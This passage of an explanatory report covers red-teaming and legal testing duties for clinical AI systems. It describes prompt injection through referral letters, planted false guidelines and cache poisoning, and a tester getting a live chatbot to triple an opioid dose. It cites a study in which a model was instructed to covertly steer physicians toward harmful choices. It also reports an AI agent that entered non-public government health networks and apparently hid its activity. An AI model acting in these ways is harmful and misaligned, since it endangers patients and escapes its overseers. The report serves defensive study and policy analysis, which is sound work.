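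A model with a high average score can still fail badly on individual scenarios. In the same study, Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 out of 1 but scored zero on at least one scenario. GPT-4o had a lower average of 0.948, but its worst score was 0.47. A red team should therefore report the average and describe every seriously harmful answer.

### Why one run isn't enough

A September 2026 study in Communications Medicine measured how much a model's answers vary when researchers repeat a question. The Mount Sinai-led team gave 20 openly available models 601 cases in which someone asks for something unsafe, such as skipping a follow-up scan to save time. Each case offered two harmful and two safe options, according to *LLMs Can Do Medical Harm*, Omar's supplement to an earlier version of the study. Some versions of the cases added pressure, such as an order from a senior doctor.

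According to Market Business News, only 80.4% of the groups of ten matched runs gave the same response category all ten times. In the other groups, about one in five, a single run could have given a different result from the next. A model might switch between two safe options, but some groups switched between safe and harmful ones.

If a system gives a harmful answer to a question one time in ten, a single run will miss the problem 90% of the time. Ten runs will miss it 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and the team needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Running every attack 29 times takes a lot of time and computing, so a team might run all its attacks a few times and run the ones that could do the most harm more often.

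The model's settings also affect the results. Pan and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word, to zero wherever the model allowed it. This makes results easier to reproduce but hides much of the variation that users would see. Feier and colleagues kept the default settings. A hospital should test with the settings it uses.

The choice of cases also made a difference. In the supplement, answers to the 501 synthetic cases contained harmful choices 9.6% of the time without added pressure and 11.5% of the time under a senior doctor's order. But *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, the preprint of apparently the same study, gives an overall rate of 16.6% when the prompt had no safety reminder. For that to be right, the rate for the 100 cases based on real discharge notes must have been much higher, probably around 40%. The two sets contained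 different requests, so realism may not fully explain the gap. Still, a red team that uses only synthetic cases could underestimate the danger, so it would be sensible to add some based on real notes with all identifying details removed.

### What zero successes in 300 attempts means

Suppose the team makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. The true success rate, p, could still be above zero. The chance of no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

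(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If none of 300 attempts succeeds, the team can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a success.

Wang, Zhang and Yagemann recommend using the Wilson interval when some attempts succeed, because it works better for small percentages than the usual plus-or-minus formula. With 12 successes in 300 attempts, the observed rate is 4% and the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 2.3% to 6.9%.

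Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent. Thirty prompts run ten times each provide less information than 300 different prompts, because a prompt that fails once will probably fail again. If all ten runs of each prompt gave the same result, the team would have only 30 independent attempts, and the upper bound would be 9.5%.

The bound also applies only to attacks like those the team tried. If all 300 attempts used text in referral letters, the result doesn't measure the risk from a poisoned cache. Even for referral letters, it covers only attacks produced in the same way as the team's own, while a real attacker searches for one that works instead of picking attacks at random.

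### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of test prompts is easy to repeat and good for comparing versions, but developers can train a model on it or repair only the failures it covers. It also can't adapt to each reply, as a real attacker does. For example, Mindgard's testers invented regulatory updates based on a cutoff date that Doctronic's chatbot had just disclosed, so no list of prompts written beforehand would have contained them.

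The DAS privacy test shows how a fixed set of requests can make a defence look better than it is. Adding a warning to follow privacy law reduced leaks from 86% to 67% of scenarios, so a team that only repeated its original requests would have reported a useful improvement. Pan and colleagues then took the models that still leaked in fewer than 80% of scenarios, tested them with disguised requests, and reported an average leak rate of 91%. Even the most resistant model, Claude Sonnet 4, leaked in 73% of scenarios. The most effective disguise was a reminder within the request to keep the patient's information confidential.

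Something similar happened with the hashing networks for photographs, where adversarial training protected much better against an older attack than against the newer PgA.

The 94% failure rate on exam questions is weaker evidence for adaptation, because the attacking agent had up to five tries at each question. If each try independently had a 43% chance of success, at least one of five would also succeed 94% of the time. To separate the effect of adaptation from that of repeated tries, a tester would have to give a non-adaptive attacker the same number of tries. The open-ended health questions avoid this problem because the agent made only one change, aimed at something the model had just done correctly, and still caused a failure in 76% of cases.

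DAS adapts only within limits. On the exam questions, its agent has six tools and can't invent more, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that developers could tune their models to resist those six. A hospital's red team should therefore keep a fixed set of tests for comparing versions, spend the rest of its time on new attacks, and report the two sets of results separately. For the new attacks, it should also state how many attempts it made and what it knew about the system, because finding no successful attack in an afternoon of typing questions is much weaker evidence of security than finding none in two weeks with access to the search model.

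### Repair and retest

The repair should address the part of the system that failed. If a false guideline caused the harmful answers, the hospital has to remove it, restrict who can upload documents, and clear every cached answer based on it. Training the model to reject that particular text would leave the document library open to other false guidelines.

The team then repeats the original attacks and tries new variations, in case the repair stops only the exact wording already tested. It also reruns the ordinary questions, because a filter that blocks attacks may block genuine letters too.

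Confirming a small improvement takes many attempts. In the Communications Medicine study, a short reminder to verify or escalate unsafe requests reduced harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, a difference the researchers could measure precisely because they had more than 10 million answers. A hospital would need roughly 425 independent attempts before adding the reminder and 425 after it for an 80% chance of detecting the same improvement. With 100 attempts each, it probably couldn't tell the improvement from chance. The reminder also failed to help one of the 20 models, so the hospital can't assume that a fix that worked elsewhere will work on its own system.

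## What security testing does the law already require?

Manufacturers and hospitals that run exercises like these mostly do so by choice. Several laws cover parts of the work, as do official guidance and voluntary standards, which have less force. An authority can punish a company that breaks a statute or regulation. Official guidance describes what a regulator expects, and a company may depart from it if it meets the law another way. Industry and professional bodies write the voluntary standards, and companies follow them mainly because regulators and customers accept them as good evidence.

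Many of the rules also apply mainly when a company seeks permission to sell its product. At that point, the hypothetical hospital assistant has no hospital guidelines in its library, no cached answers and no staff accounts, so testing can't show how well the hospital protects them.

### Section 524B and cyber devices

The main binding rule in the United States is section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022. Since 29 March 2023, it has applied to anyone who asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a "cyber device". The U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* defines this as a medical device that can connect to the internet, has technological characteristics that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats, and includes software that the manufacturer validated, installed or authorised.

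The FDA reads the definition broadly. Its February 2026 guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, includes a device whose only connection is a USB port for servicing, because someone could use the port to put the device online even if the manufacturer didn't intend it. Any clinical AI system that is legally a medical device and runs on a hospital network or in the cloud would therefore qualify.

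The manufacturer of a cyber device must give the FDA a plan for finding and addressing vulnerabilities after sale, including a procedure for disclosing them. It must also maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and supply a software bill of materials, which lists every software component in the product. After sale, it must release patches as soon as possible for critical vulnerabilities that could cause "uncontrolled risks". The FDA uses that term for an unacceptable risk of harm to patients that existing safeguards don't adequately reduce. The manufacturer can patch known vulnerabilities that are unacceptable but not critical on a regular cycle that it has justified. Failing to maintain the processes or release the patches is a prohibited act, so these duties are enforceable while the product is in use.

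But section 524B does not explicitly require testing. A manufacturer could try to meet the monitoring duty by watching public vulnerability databases and waiting for researchers to report problems. Those databases may list a flaw in widely used software such as vLLM, but they won't list a semantic cache that confuses adult and child doses in one particular product, so somebody has to test for that.

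The patching duty is also hard to apply to AI. The FDA defines a vulnerability as any exploitable weakness in a system, its procedures, its controls or human behaviour, which covers prompt injection. It defines a patch more narrowly, as an action that modifies the device's code, so removing a false guideline and the cached answers based on it may not count. Prompt injection has no complete repair, and the statute doesn't specify how many successful attacks are acceptable.

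Section 524B places the duties on whoever submits the application, normally the manufacturer. It places none on the hospital, even though the hospital controls the guideline library and the user accounts. The section does not automatically cover devices that the FDA authorised before it took effect, but it does apply to a new submission for a modified version.

Congress also let the FDA set further requirements by regulation for demonstrating that a cyber device is secure, and manufacturers must meet them. The FDA notes that it has this power but no obligation to use it. The agency might therefore be able to require regular attack tests on cyber devices without a new statute.

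### What the FDA recommends on testing

The February 2026 guidance is much more specific than the statute, but it isn't binding. When the FDA writes that a manufacturer "should" do something, that is a recommendation and not a requirement, according to the introduction reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

The FDA recommends threat modelling throughout the design process. The threat model should state its assumptions and cover every part of the system, including risks from suppliers, installation, maintenance and disposal. The FDA suggests assuming that the hospital's network is hostile and that an attacker on it can alter, drop or replay data. This assumption doesn't cover every attack on the assistant. For example, a patient can add hidden text to a referral letter without tampering with the network, because the hospital accepts the letter through the normal channel.

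Manufacturers usually assess safety risks partly by their probability. The FDA considers it impossible to estimate the probability of an attack, because no one can predict from past incidents what a deliberate attacker will do. It recommends assessing how easily someone could exploit each weakness instead. If a penetration tester exploits a weakness, the manufacturer should expect it to become easier for attackers to exploit over the product's life. This approach suits AI well, because an attacker can keep trying.

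The guidance then lists kinds of test. The right-hand column of the table applies them to the hospital assistant.

| Recommended test | What the tester does | What it could find in the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse and misuse cases | Supplies unexpected or malformed inputs | Prompt injection, if the tester thinks to include it |
| Fuzz testing | Uses a program to generate malformed inputs | A letter file that crashes the software, but probably not a well-written false guideline |
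| Vulnerability chaining | Combines several weaknesses | A false guideline that stays in the cache after its deletion |
| Scanning for known vulnerabilities | Compares the software with published flaws | An unpatched version of vLLM |
| Code and component analysis | Looks for unsafe code, fixed passwords and hidden components | Ordinary software flaws, but not a backdoor in the model's parameters |
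| Penetration testing | Tries to discover and exploit weaknesses | Anything the scope allows |

A penetration test report submitted to the FDA should describe the testers' expertise and their independence from the developers, as well as the scope, duration, methods and results of the test. The FDA says that manufacturers may sometimes need an outside firm. If they use one, they should submit its original report and explain why they left any problem unfixed.

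These reports go to the FDA before sale. For products already in use, the FDA recommends testing at regular intervals that reflect the risk, and gives "annually" as an example. It also recommends that manufacturers include periodic security testing in their plan for handling vulnerabilities after sale. Manufacturers of cyber devices must have this plan, but they don't have to test at the recommended intervals.

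Guidance can still affect which products reach the market. In one FDA example, alarm software for a nursing station lacks encryption against a newly identified threat. The FDA could ask the manufacturer for more evidence and would probably refuse clearance if the answer was inadequate. A manufacturer that submits no penetration test therefore takes a considerable commercial risk.

The FDA has less influence after clearance, when the manufacturer no longer needs its permission to start selling. Makers of the highest-risk devices have to file annual reports, and the FDA recommends including the share of vulnerabilities patched, how long it took to patch them and how long the patches took to reach devices in use. These are useful measures of maintenance, but a company could score perfectly on all of them without testing how its model responds to a planted guideline.

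### Whether the FDA names attacks on AI

The February 2026 guidance mentions AI only once, stating that its general security objectives also apply to devices containing AI. It doesn't name prompt injection, data poisoning, adversarial examples or any other attack specific to AI. A tester could include these attacks under "abuse and misuse cases", but a manufacturer could also run every test on the list without considering them.

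Some of the general advice carries over. The FDA recommends verifying that software and configuration files are authentic before the device runs them, which would catch an altered model file if the manufacturer applied the check to the model's parameters. Its advice that devices check whether outside data are well formed and values fall within safe limits is less helpful. A false guideline that recommends scans twelve months apart would pass both checks, because it is well-formed text and twelve months is a normal interval. The FDA also notes that cryptographic checks can't establish whether data are valid.

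The FDA deals with AI more directly in a separate document on AI-enabled devices, which is still a draft. According to Morrison Foerster (2025), the draft, released in January 2025, covers the design, development, deployment and maintenance of devices with at least one AI function. The examples of threats in its cybersecurity section include data poisoning, model evasion (the use of adversarial examples) and model theft.

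Taylor (2026) reported on 2 October, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that the FDA had made finalising this draft a top priority for the coming twelve months. The FDA also plans to draft guidance on generative AI. An earlier agenda had put the final version on the FDA's B-list of lower priorities, so the change is encouraging. But the agenda is only a plan, and even the final version would be a recommendation.

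For now, a manufacturer looking for advice on AI attacks can use CR515, a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a US standards body. In a March press release, AAMI (2026) describes it as guidance on security threats during data collection, design, deployment, use and maintenance. AAMI's committee chose a short consensus report instead of a full standard because the threats were developing quickly.

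The FDA has added CR515 to its database of recognised standards, so a manufacturer can cite it in an application with some confidence that the FDA accepts the report's approach. Following CR515 is still voluntary, and the FDA's recognition of this concise report doesn't create a required set of tests.

The FDA is also reconsidering how to regulate generative AI in devices. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, which is neither draft guidance nor policy (National Law Review, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). The paper raises the possibility that manufacturers would have to monitor the underlying foundation model as well as their own product. Its 26 questions also cover AI agents and master files on foundation models (Lenz, *Regulating a Moving Target*, 2026). In a master file, a supplier gives the FDA technical details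 that it doesn't want to share with its customers. Master files could help with security reviews, since a manufacturer that rents a model often can't inspect its parameters or training data.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). The lack of a binding duty to test products in use would then matter more, because ordinary monitoring is unlikely to reveal a backdoor that no attacker has triggered yet.

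### Changes to an authorised device

A manufacturer that replaces its model may need a new FDA submission, but the security part of that submission can be short. The FDA lists algorithm changes among those unlikely to affect cybersecurity, provided that the architecture, software structure and connectivity stay the same. Instead of full security documentation, the manufacturer can then state whether the device has any critical vulnerabilities and whether it has repaired any since the last authorisation. It must also supply the software bill of materials, and the vulnerability plan if the FDA doesn't already have it.

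This makes sense for much conventional software but is doubtful for language models. Lee, Jun and colleagues attacked three chatbots in the same way and found some easier to mislead than others. Swapping one of these models for another could make a product much easier to attack, even if the manufacturer changed neither the connections nor the surrounding software. The FDA's wording leaves room for judgement, because it describes only what is generally true, and the agency says it will consider known security concerns whatever kind of change the manufacturer proposes.

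A manufacturer can use a predetermined change control plan to ask the FDA to authorise future changes in advance. Changes that stay within the authorised plan need no new submission. Akin Gump's *FDA Finalizes PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024) lists the plan's three parts: the planned changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. The current version of this guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

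None of the three parts specifically concerns security. Section 524B requires security documents with a submission, so a change made under the plan, which needs no new submission, doesn't require new ones. The manufacturer must still maintain secure processes and release patches. It could use the plan to improve security by including a fixed set of attacks in the validation method and setting a maximum success rate that no new version may exceed.

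The plan covers changes that the manufacturer foresees and makes. A hospital also changes how easy the assistant is to attack when it adds 50 guidelines to the library or loosens the cache's similarity threshold, but the manufacturer may not know about these changes.

### Clinical tools outside US device law

Many clinical AI tools aren't legally medical devices, so section 524B doesn't apply to them. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software for hospital administration, electronic patient records and general wellness from device law, subject to conditions. Billing tools and scribes that only draft notes usually fall outside device law.

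The Act also excludes some software that advises health professionals. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images, and the professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently rather than rely mainly on the software. The FDA updated its guidance on this exclusion and on wellness products in January 2026. Arnold & Porter's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products* (2026) predicts that more AI tools will reach the market without FDA review as a result, though the guidance doesn't expressly change the FDA's approach to AI.

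The hospital assistant would probably have functions on both sides of this boundary. Its answers from guidelines might qualify for the exclusion if it shows physicians the passages it used, but its X-ray search probably counts as a device because it analyses medical images. But the FDA asks manufacturers to consider whether an attacker could use a non-device function to interfere with a device function.

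When a tool falls wholly outside device law, the exclusion relies on the physician, who is supposed to catch errors by checking the basis of the recommendation. Some attacks defeat this safeguard. If someone has planted a false guideline and the tool bases its recommendation on it, a physician who checks the recommendation against that guideline will find that the two match.

Language models are the largest part of this gap. According to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the US market used generative AI in a regulated way as of September 2026. If so, section 524B doesn't cover nearly all the clinical chatbots, scribes and assistants now in use in the US. It mainly covers image classifiers and other conventional AI, for which adversarial examples are the more relevant attack.

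### US law on patient data

The Security Rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires hospitals, insurers and their contractors to analyse the risks to electronic patient data and to evaluate their safeguards periodically. It doesn't set an interval or explicitly require a penetration test.

In January 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed requiring hospitals to scan for vulnerabilities at least every six months and run a penetration test at least every twelve. The department had not finalised the proposal by the end of 2025, but it may have issued a final rule since.

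Even a final rule along those lines would cover only part of the problem. HIPAA protects the data at risk when an attacker edits a patient's record or steals an index of embeddings made from patient notes, but a false guideline contains no patient data. A hospital could also scan its network and run a conventional penetration test on schedule without asking the assistant any medical questions.

### The EU's rules for medical devices and AI

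The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security. They must also specify the security measures that a hospital needs to run the software safely. Official EU guidance on cybersecurity, first published in 2019, recommends security testing, such as fuzz testing, vulnerability scanning and penetration testing. As in the United States, manufacturers are bound by the general duty but aren't legally required to run the specific tests listed in the guidance.

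After a device is sold, the manufacturer must collect and analyse data on its safety and performance throughout its life. The manufacturer must update a safety report every year for the higher-risk classes and at least every two years for class IIa, which includes much diagnostic software. It normally has 15 days to report a serious incident, and less if a patient has died. These monitoring duties are strong, but they depend on someone noticing harm, and a physician who follows a wrong recommendation may never learn that an attacker caused it.

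The EU's AI Act is more explicit about attacks. It classes an AI medical device as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale, as it does for most software that helps diagnose or treat patients. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

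Article 15 doesn't name prompt injection or cache poisoning, but its general wording should cover both when an outsider is responsible. It less clearly covers attacks by insiders, because a hospital employee with permission to upload guidelines may not be an "unauthorised third party", even if planting a false guideline is forbidden. A court might still apply the article to insiders, since it also requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity overall.

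Other articles come closer to a duty to test. Article 9 requires developers to test high-risk systems before sale against measures and thresholds set in advance. Article 17 requires them to document which test procedures they will carry out before, during and after development, and how often. Article 72 requires them to have a system for monitoring whether the product still meets the Act's requirements, including those in Article 15. Testing only once would be hard to justify under these articles. But the developer chooses the tests and the interval, and the Act doesn't require anyone to imitate an attacker.

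The EU AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply to medical devices yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to two dates, according to a National Law Review report that month. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists separately, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, including medical devices. The separate list includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so developers of those may have to comply from December 2027.

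High-risk systems already on the market when the Act's duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A hospital could therefore keep using an unchanged diagnostic system for years without Article 15 applying to it.

A further reform could remove most of these duties for medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the devices to a part of the AI Act under which Article 15 and the other high-risk requirements don't apply directly. If Parliament and the member states adopt the proposal, the August 2028 date will matter much less to manufacturers, and their duties on AI attacks will depend on whether the Commission later writes similar requirements into the device rules.

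NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive for essential services, also requires large and medium-sized hospitals to manage security risks and to have procedures for assessing whether their measures work. Like HIPAA, it sets no interval for penetration tests and gives no instructions for testing AI.

### Britain's yearly penetration test

The National Health Service in England limits how old a supplier's security test can be, through its purchasing rules rather than device law. Its Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, introduced in 2021, asked suppliers for a summary of an external penetration test from the previous twelve months. The test had to cover the ten web-application risks listed by OWASP, a non-profit security organisation.

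The NHS criteria are broader than section 524B because they apply to digital health products whether or not they are medical devices. But the OWASP list used in the yearly test covers ordinary web software. A supplier could pass without testing for prompt injection or data poisoning, which are on OWASP's separate list for language models.

### Does any regulator require adversarial testing?

Almost no regulator in the United States, the EU or the UK requires adversarial testing of medical AI. Two EU laws are exceptions, and the FDA has more influence than the absence of a requirement suggests.

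Article 55 of the AI Act, which has applied since August 2025, explicitly requires adversarial testing. It covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations belongs to this group. If the hospital assistant runs on such a model, the model's developer has a legal duty to test it by attacking it. However, this testing is meant to find large-scale risks to society, and it doesn't cover the hospital's guideline library, cache or X-ray search. A developer could therefore comply with Article 55 without finding out whether the assistant recommends the wrong date for a scan.

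The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of connected products to test the products' security regularly. Most of its duties start on 11 December 2027. It excludes products covered by the Medical Device Regulation, so the maker of a connected baby monitor will have a clearer duty to keep testing it than the maker of an AI that reads chest X-rays. The Act may cover some clinical software that isn't a medical device, such as an installed scribe program. It doesn't explicitly require tests to include attacks on AI, but tests of such software would be incomplete without them.

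The FDA can refuse to clear a product whose security evidence is inadequate, so in practice a manufacturer may have little choice but to run a penetration test before sale. The manufacturer has much more freedom to decide whether that test includes the AI model and whether to repeat it.

It is therefore more accurate to say only that none of the three jurisdictions has a binding rule in force that requires anyone to keep testing a complete clinical AI system, including its model, documents and cache, by attacking it while it is in use with patients.

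| Duty or recommendation | Who holds it | When or how often | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US section 524B: vulnerability plan, secure processes and patches | Manufacturer of a cyber device | Plan before sale; patches on a regular cycle, or as soon as possible if critical | Binding |
| FDA guidance, February 2026: threat modelling, vulnerability tests and penetration tests | Device manufacturer | Before sale, then at regular intervals, such as annually | Recommendation |
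| FDA draft on AI-enabled devices, January 2025: includes threats specific to AI | Device manufacturer | Across the device's life | Draft recommendation |
| AAMI CR515: security threats to machine-learning devices | Device manufacturer | Across the device's life | Voluntary, recognised by the FDA |
| HIPAA Security Rule: risk analysis and evaluation | Hospitals, insurers and contractors | Periodically, with no fixed interval | Binding |
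| Proposed HIPAA changes: vulnerability scans and penetration tests | Hospitals, insurers and contractors | Every 6 months and every 12 months | Proposed in January 2025; not final at the end of that year |
| EU Medical Device Regulation: software security and monitoring after sale | Device manufacturer | Before sale and throughout the device's life | Binding |
| EU AI Act, Articles 9, 15, 17 and 72: testing, resistance to attack and monitoring | Developer of a high-risk system | Before sale, then at intervals the developer sets | Binding for medical devices from August 2028, unless reform changes this |
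| EU AI Act, Article 55: adversarial testing | Developer of a highly capable general-purpose model | No fixed interval | Binding since August 2025 |
| EU NIS2 directive: checks on whether security measures work | Large and medium-sized hospitals | No fixed interval | Binding through national law |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act: regular security tests | Manufacturer of connected products, excluding medical devices | Regularly, with no fixed interval | Binding from December 2027 |
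| NHS England criteria: external penetration test | Supplier of digital health products | Within the previous 12 months | Purchasing requirement |

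## Is the danger to patients great enough to justify a legal duty?

The lack of a rule matters only if attacks on clinical AI put patients in real danger. Attacks often succeed in simulations, but there is much less evidence about how often anyone attempts them on systems in use. Testing also costs money that hospitals and suppliers could spend on reducing other dangers.

### Incidents outside the laboratory

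The best evidence would be a confirmed attack that harmed a patient. Two public incident trackers have entries that appear to record one, but both describe the experiment by Lee, Jun and colleagues, which used simulated patients, so no one took the thalidomide. The AI Incident Database includes Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026). The OECD monitor's entry on the same story, *Medical AI Chatbots Vulnerable to Prompt Injection Attacks, Risking Harmful Advice*, classes it as an "AI Incident" on the grounds that the harm was real, but an AI program generated that explanation, and it is wrong.

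Neither entry documents an injured patient, nor do the published accounts of Mindgard's test of Doctronic. This is weak evidence that no attack has injured a patient, because regulators' notices or hospitals' own files may contain cases that the trackers lack, and a wrong recommendation looks much the same whether an attacker or an ordinary error caused it. An investigator would have to examine the prompts, the cache and the document library to tell the difference, and would need a reason to do so.

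Mindgard did show that a live medical product could fail. Its testers got the chatbot to triple the OxyContin dose and, according to Axios, to reclassify methamphetamine as an "unrestricted therapeutic". Most of the changes lasted only for that conversation, but SC Media reports that a tripled dose could also get into a SOAP note, a standard clinical record format, which could then go to a clinician for approval. Besides the safeguards it described for the Utah version, Doctronic said that a licensed physician reviews prescriptions nationwide before authorising them.

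Doctronic's handling of the report is less reassuring, if Mindgard's account is right. Mindgard contacted Doctronic's support team on 23 January and got an automated message on 25 January saying the issue was resolved. On 27 January it wrote again to say that the flaws remained and that it planned to publish. Doctronic closed the ticket on 29 January. Mindgard sells AI security testing, so it has a commercial interest in the continuous testing its chief product officer recommended.

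The Utah pilot has had safety problems of a more ordinary kind. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that several medicines, including one for irregular heartbeats, had come off the renewal list after safety concerns. The head of Utah's AI office said the system had so far been too cautious, often passing uncontroversial decisions to doctors.

AI agents have also entered health systems without authorisation. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) cites the Cloud Security Alliance's account of an OpenAI agent that was researching public health spending in Australia in mid-2026. The agent entered non-public parts of a government network holding information on the country's universal health programme, and appeared to try to hide its activity. The incident is a reason to worry about agents with access to health networks, but it isn't an example of an attack on clinical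 AI, because the AI was the intruder.

Bettelheim also describes a 2024 leak in Ontario that involved no attacker. A transcription bot joined a hospital meeting through an old calendar invitation, recorded discussions of seven patients, and emailed a summary to 65 people, some of whom no longer worked there.

### The case against a duty

Opponents of a legal duty can point out that most of the evidence comes from simulations. For example, the Communications Medicine study of unsafe instructions explicitly doesn't estimate the risk in deployed systems, according to Market Business News' *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*.

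Many of the attacks, including the browser attack on GPT-5 and the other flagship models, also need access that an attacker could use to cause harm in simpler ways. An employee who can upload guidelines may also be able to change an order or delete a record. Attacking a public chatbot takes no special access, but the attacker is usually the user, who mostly endangers themselves by talking the chatbot into bad advice.

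This objection is good but incomplete. A patient can alter a referral letter without access to the hospital's computers. An employee who changes an order usually leaves their name on it and affects one patient. A false guideline can affect everyone with the condition it covers, and the advice appears to come from the hospital's own assistant, so an insider who wants to avoid suspicion might well prefer that method.

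Attackers also need a motive. Criminals can sell opioids, so it matters a lot that Doctronic excludes controlled substances. It's less clear how anyone would profit from a wrong date for a lung scan.

A drug company could profit from influencing prescriptions. Inc. Russia reports a Mount Sinai experiment in which researchers gave 12 language models 33 clinical scenarios, sometimes preceded by a drug advertisement. The advertisements contained no instruction to recommend anything, but the advertised drug's share of recommendations rose from 35% to 47.6%. Only 29.9% of the detailed answers mentioned the advertisement. However, most recommendations still followed clinical guidelines, and the researchers found no significant shift towards drugs that were clearly inferior or had no proven benefit. This attack may therefore be one of the less dangerous ones for patients, although it has the most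 obvious commercial motive.

Ransomware attackers have a financial motive, and their attacks have already harmed patients. In June 2024, ransomware disabled systems at Synnovis, which runs blood tests for several London hospitals. King's College Hospital later confirmed that a long wait for a blood result during the attack was among the factors that contributed to a patient's death. A hospital that hasn't tested its backups should probably do that before paying for security testing of its semantic cache.

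Money for security testing could also be spent on reducing ordinary errors. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which nearly 1,300 people had to identify a likely illness and decide what to do about it. Those who used a language model did no better than those who used web searches or their own judgement. Participants often didn't know what information to give the model, and its replies frequently mixed good advice with bad.

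A Stanford study tested models on cases in which primary care doctors had asked specialists for advice. PPC Land reports severe errors in as many as 22% of cases, about three quarters of them omissions. On safety, the best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher than the generalist physicians, and the weakest models scored 19.2 points lower. A hospital could therefore prevent a lot of harm by choosing a better model.

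A rough calculation can compare the harm from attacks with the harm from ordinary errors. Suppose an assistant answers a million questions a year and, without any attack, 0.1% of its answers are seriously harmful, or 1,000 answers. Now suppose someone plants a false guideline on a topic that accounts for 0.5% of questions. If the guideline leads to harmful answers to 15% of those questions and the hospital removes it after a month, the attack adds about 62 harmful answers. About 16 such attacks a year would match the harm from ordinary errors.

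These numbers are invented, and an attacker could choose a more common topic or stay hidden for longer. But spending as much to guard against attacks as against errors is justified only if attacks are frequent or unusually damaging.

### Do physicians catch manipulated advice?

The comparison so far counts harmful answers, but an answer harms a patient only if someone acts on it. If physicians reliably reject manipulated advice, the case for a legal duty is much weaker, at least for systems that only advise.

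*Adversarial AI easily manipulates expert physician decisions* (Yesil, 2026), a medRxiv preprint from October 2026, tested whether an AI model could steer physicians towards harmful choices. In the study, 225 physicians from 42 countries and eight clinical disciplines assessed anonymised neurocritical care cases with the model's help. The researchers instructed the same model to follow expert consensus in one version and to covertly steer physicians towards harmful choices in the other. The physicians didn't know about the second version. The results cover 2,485 decisions that the researchers had targeted.

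| Result | Model following expert consensus | Model steering towards harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 | 190 |

Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision with the adversarial model, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians suspected systematic steering. More experienced physicians weren't clearly better protected.

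The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but the study tested an extreme attack. The attacker controlled the model's instructions and could direct everything it wrote, which in practice would take an insider at the supplier or a very successful prompt injection. A single false sentence in a guideline would give an attacker much less influence. The cases were also simulated, so no pharmacist, nurse or colleague could object. Hudes points out in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* that the study hasn't been peer reviewed.

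Other experiments have had more mixed results. In a trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases. Researchers inserted serious errors into the advice for one group, and those physicians reasoned significantly worse, even though all 44 had completed 20 hours of AI training.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) found more resistance to poor AI advice among 228 US critical care physicians. Always following the AI in these difficult cases would have led to the best treatment in only 31.8% of decisions. Physicians who saw its simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, while those who saw less prescriptive advice did so 42.9% of the time. The way a system presents its advice therefore affects how well physicians can correct it.

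Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which physicians' diagnostic accuracy held steady even when the AI gave wrong advice with a convincing explanation. Medical students deferred to the wrong advice more often. Physicians also deferred more when they saw the AI's opinion first.

These results don't necessarily conflict. The sepsis system's errors were accidental, whereas the model in the October preprint was instructed to steer each decision. Physicians may be fairly good at catching accidental errors and much worse at catching deliberate ones. If so, hospitals can't take their experience with ordinary errors as evidence that clinician review will stop an attack. But this explanation is still a guess, because no experiment has compared the two kinds of error in the same physicians.

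Physicians may not discover the mistake afterwards either. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* describes an experiment in which an AI system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most physicians gave those patients more doses and then judged the drug to be more effective for them, whatever they thought of AI in general. A hospital that relies on its doctors to report suspicious results could therefore take a long time to learn of an error.

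### The case for a duty

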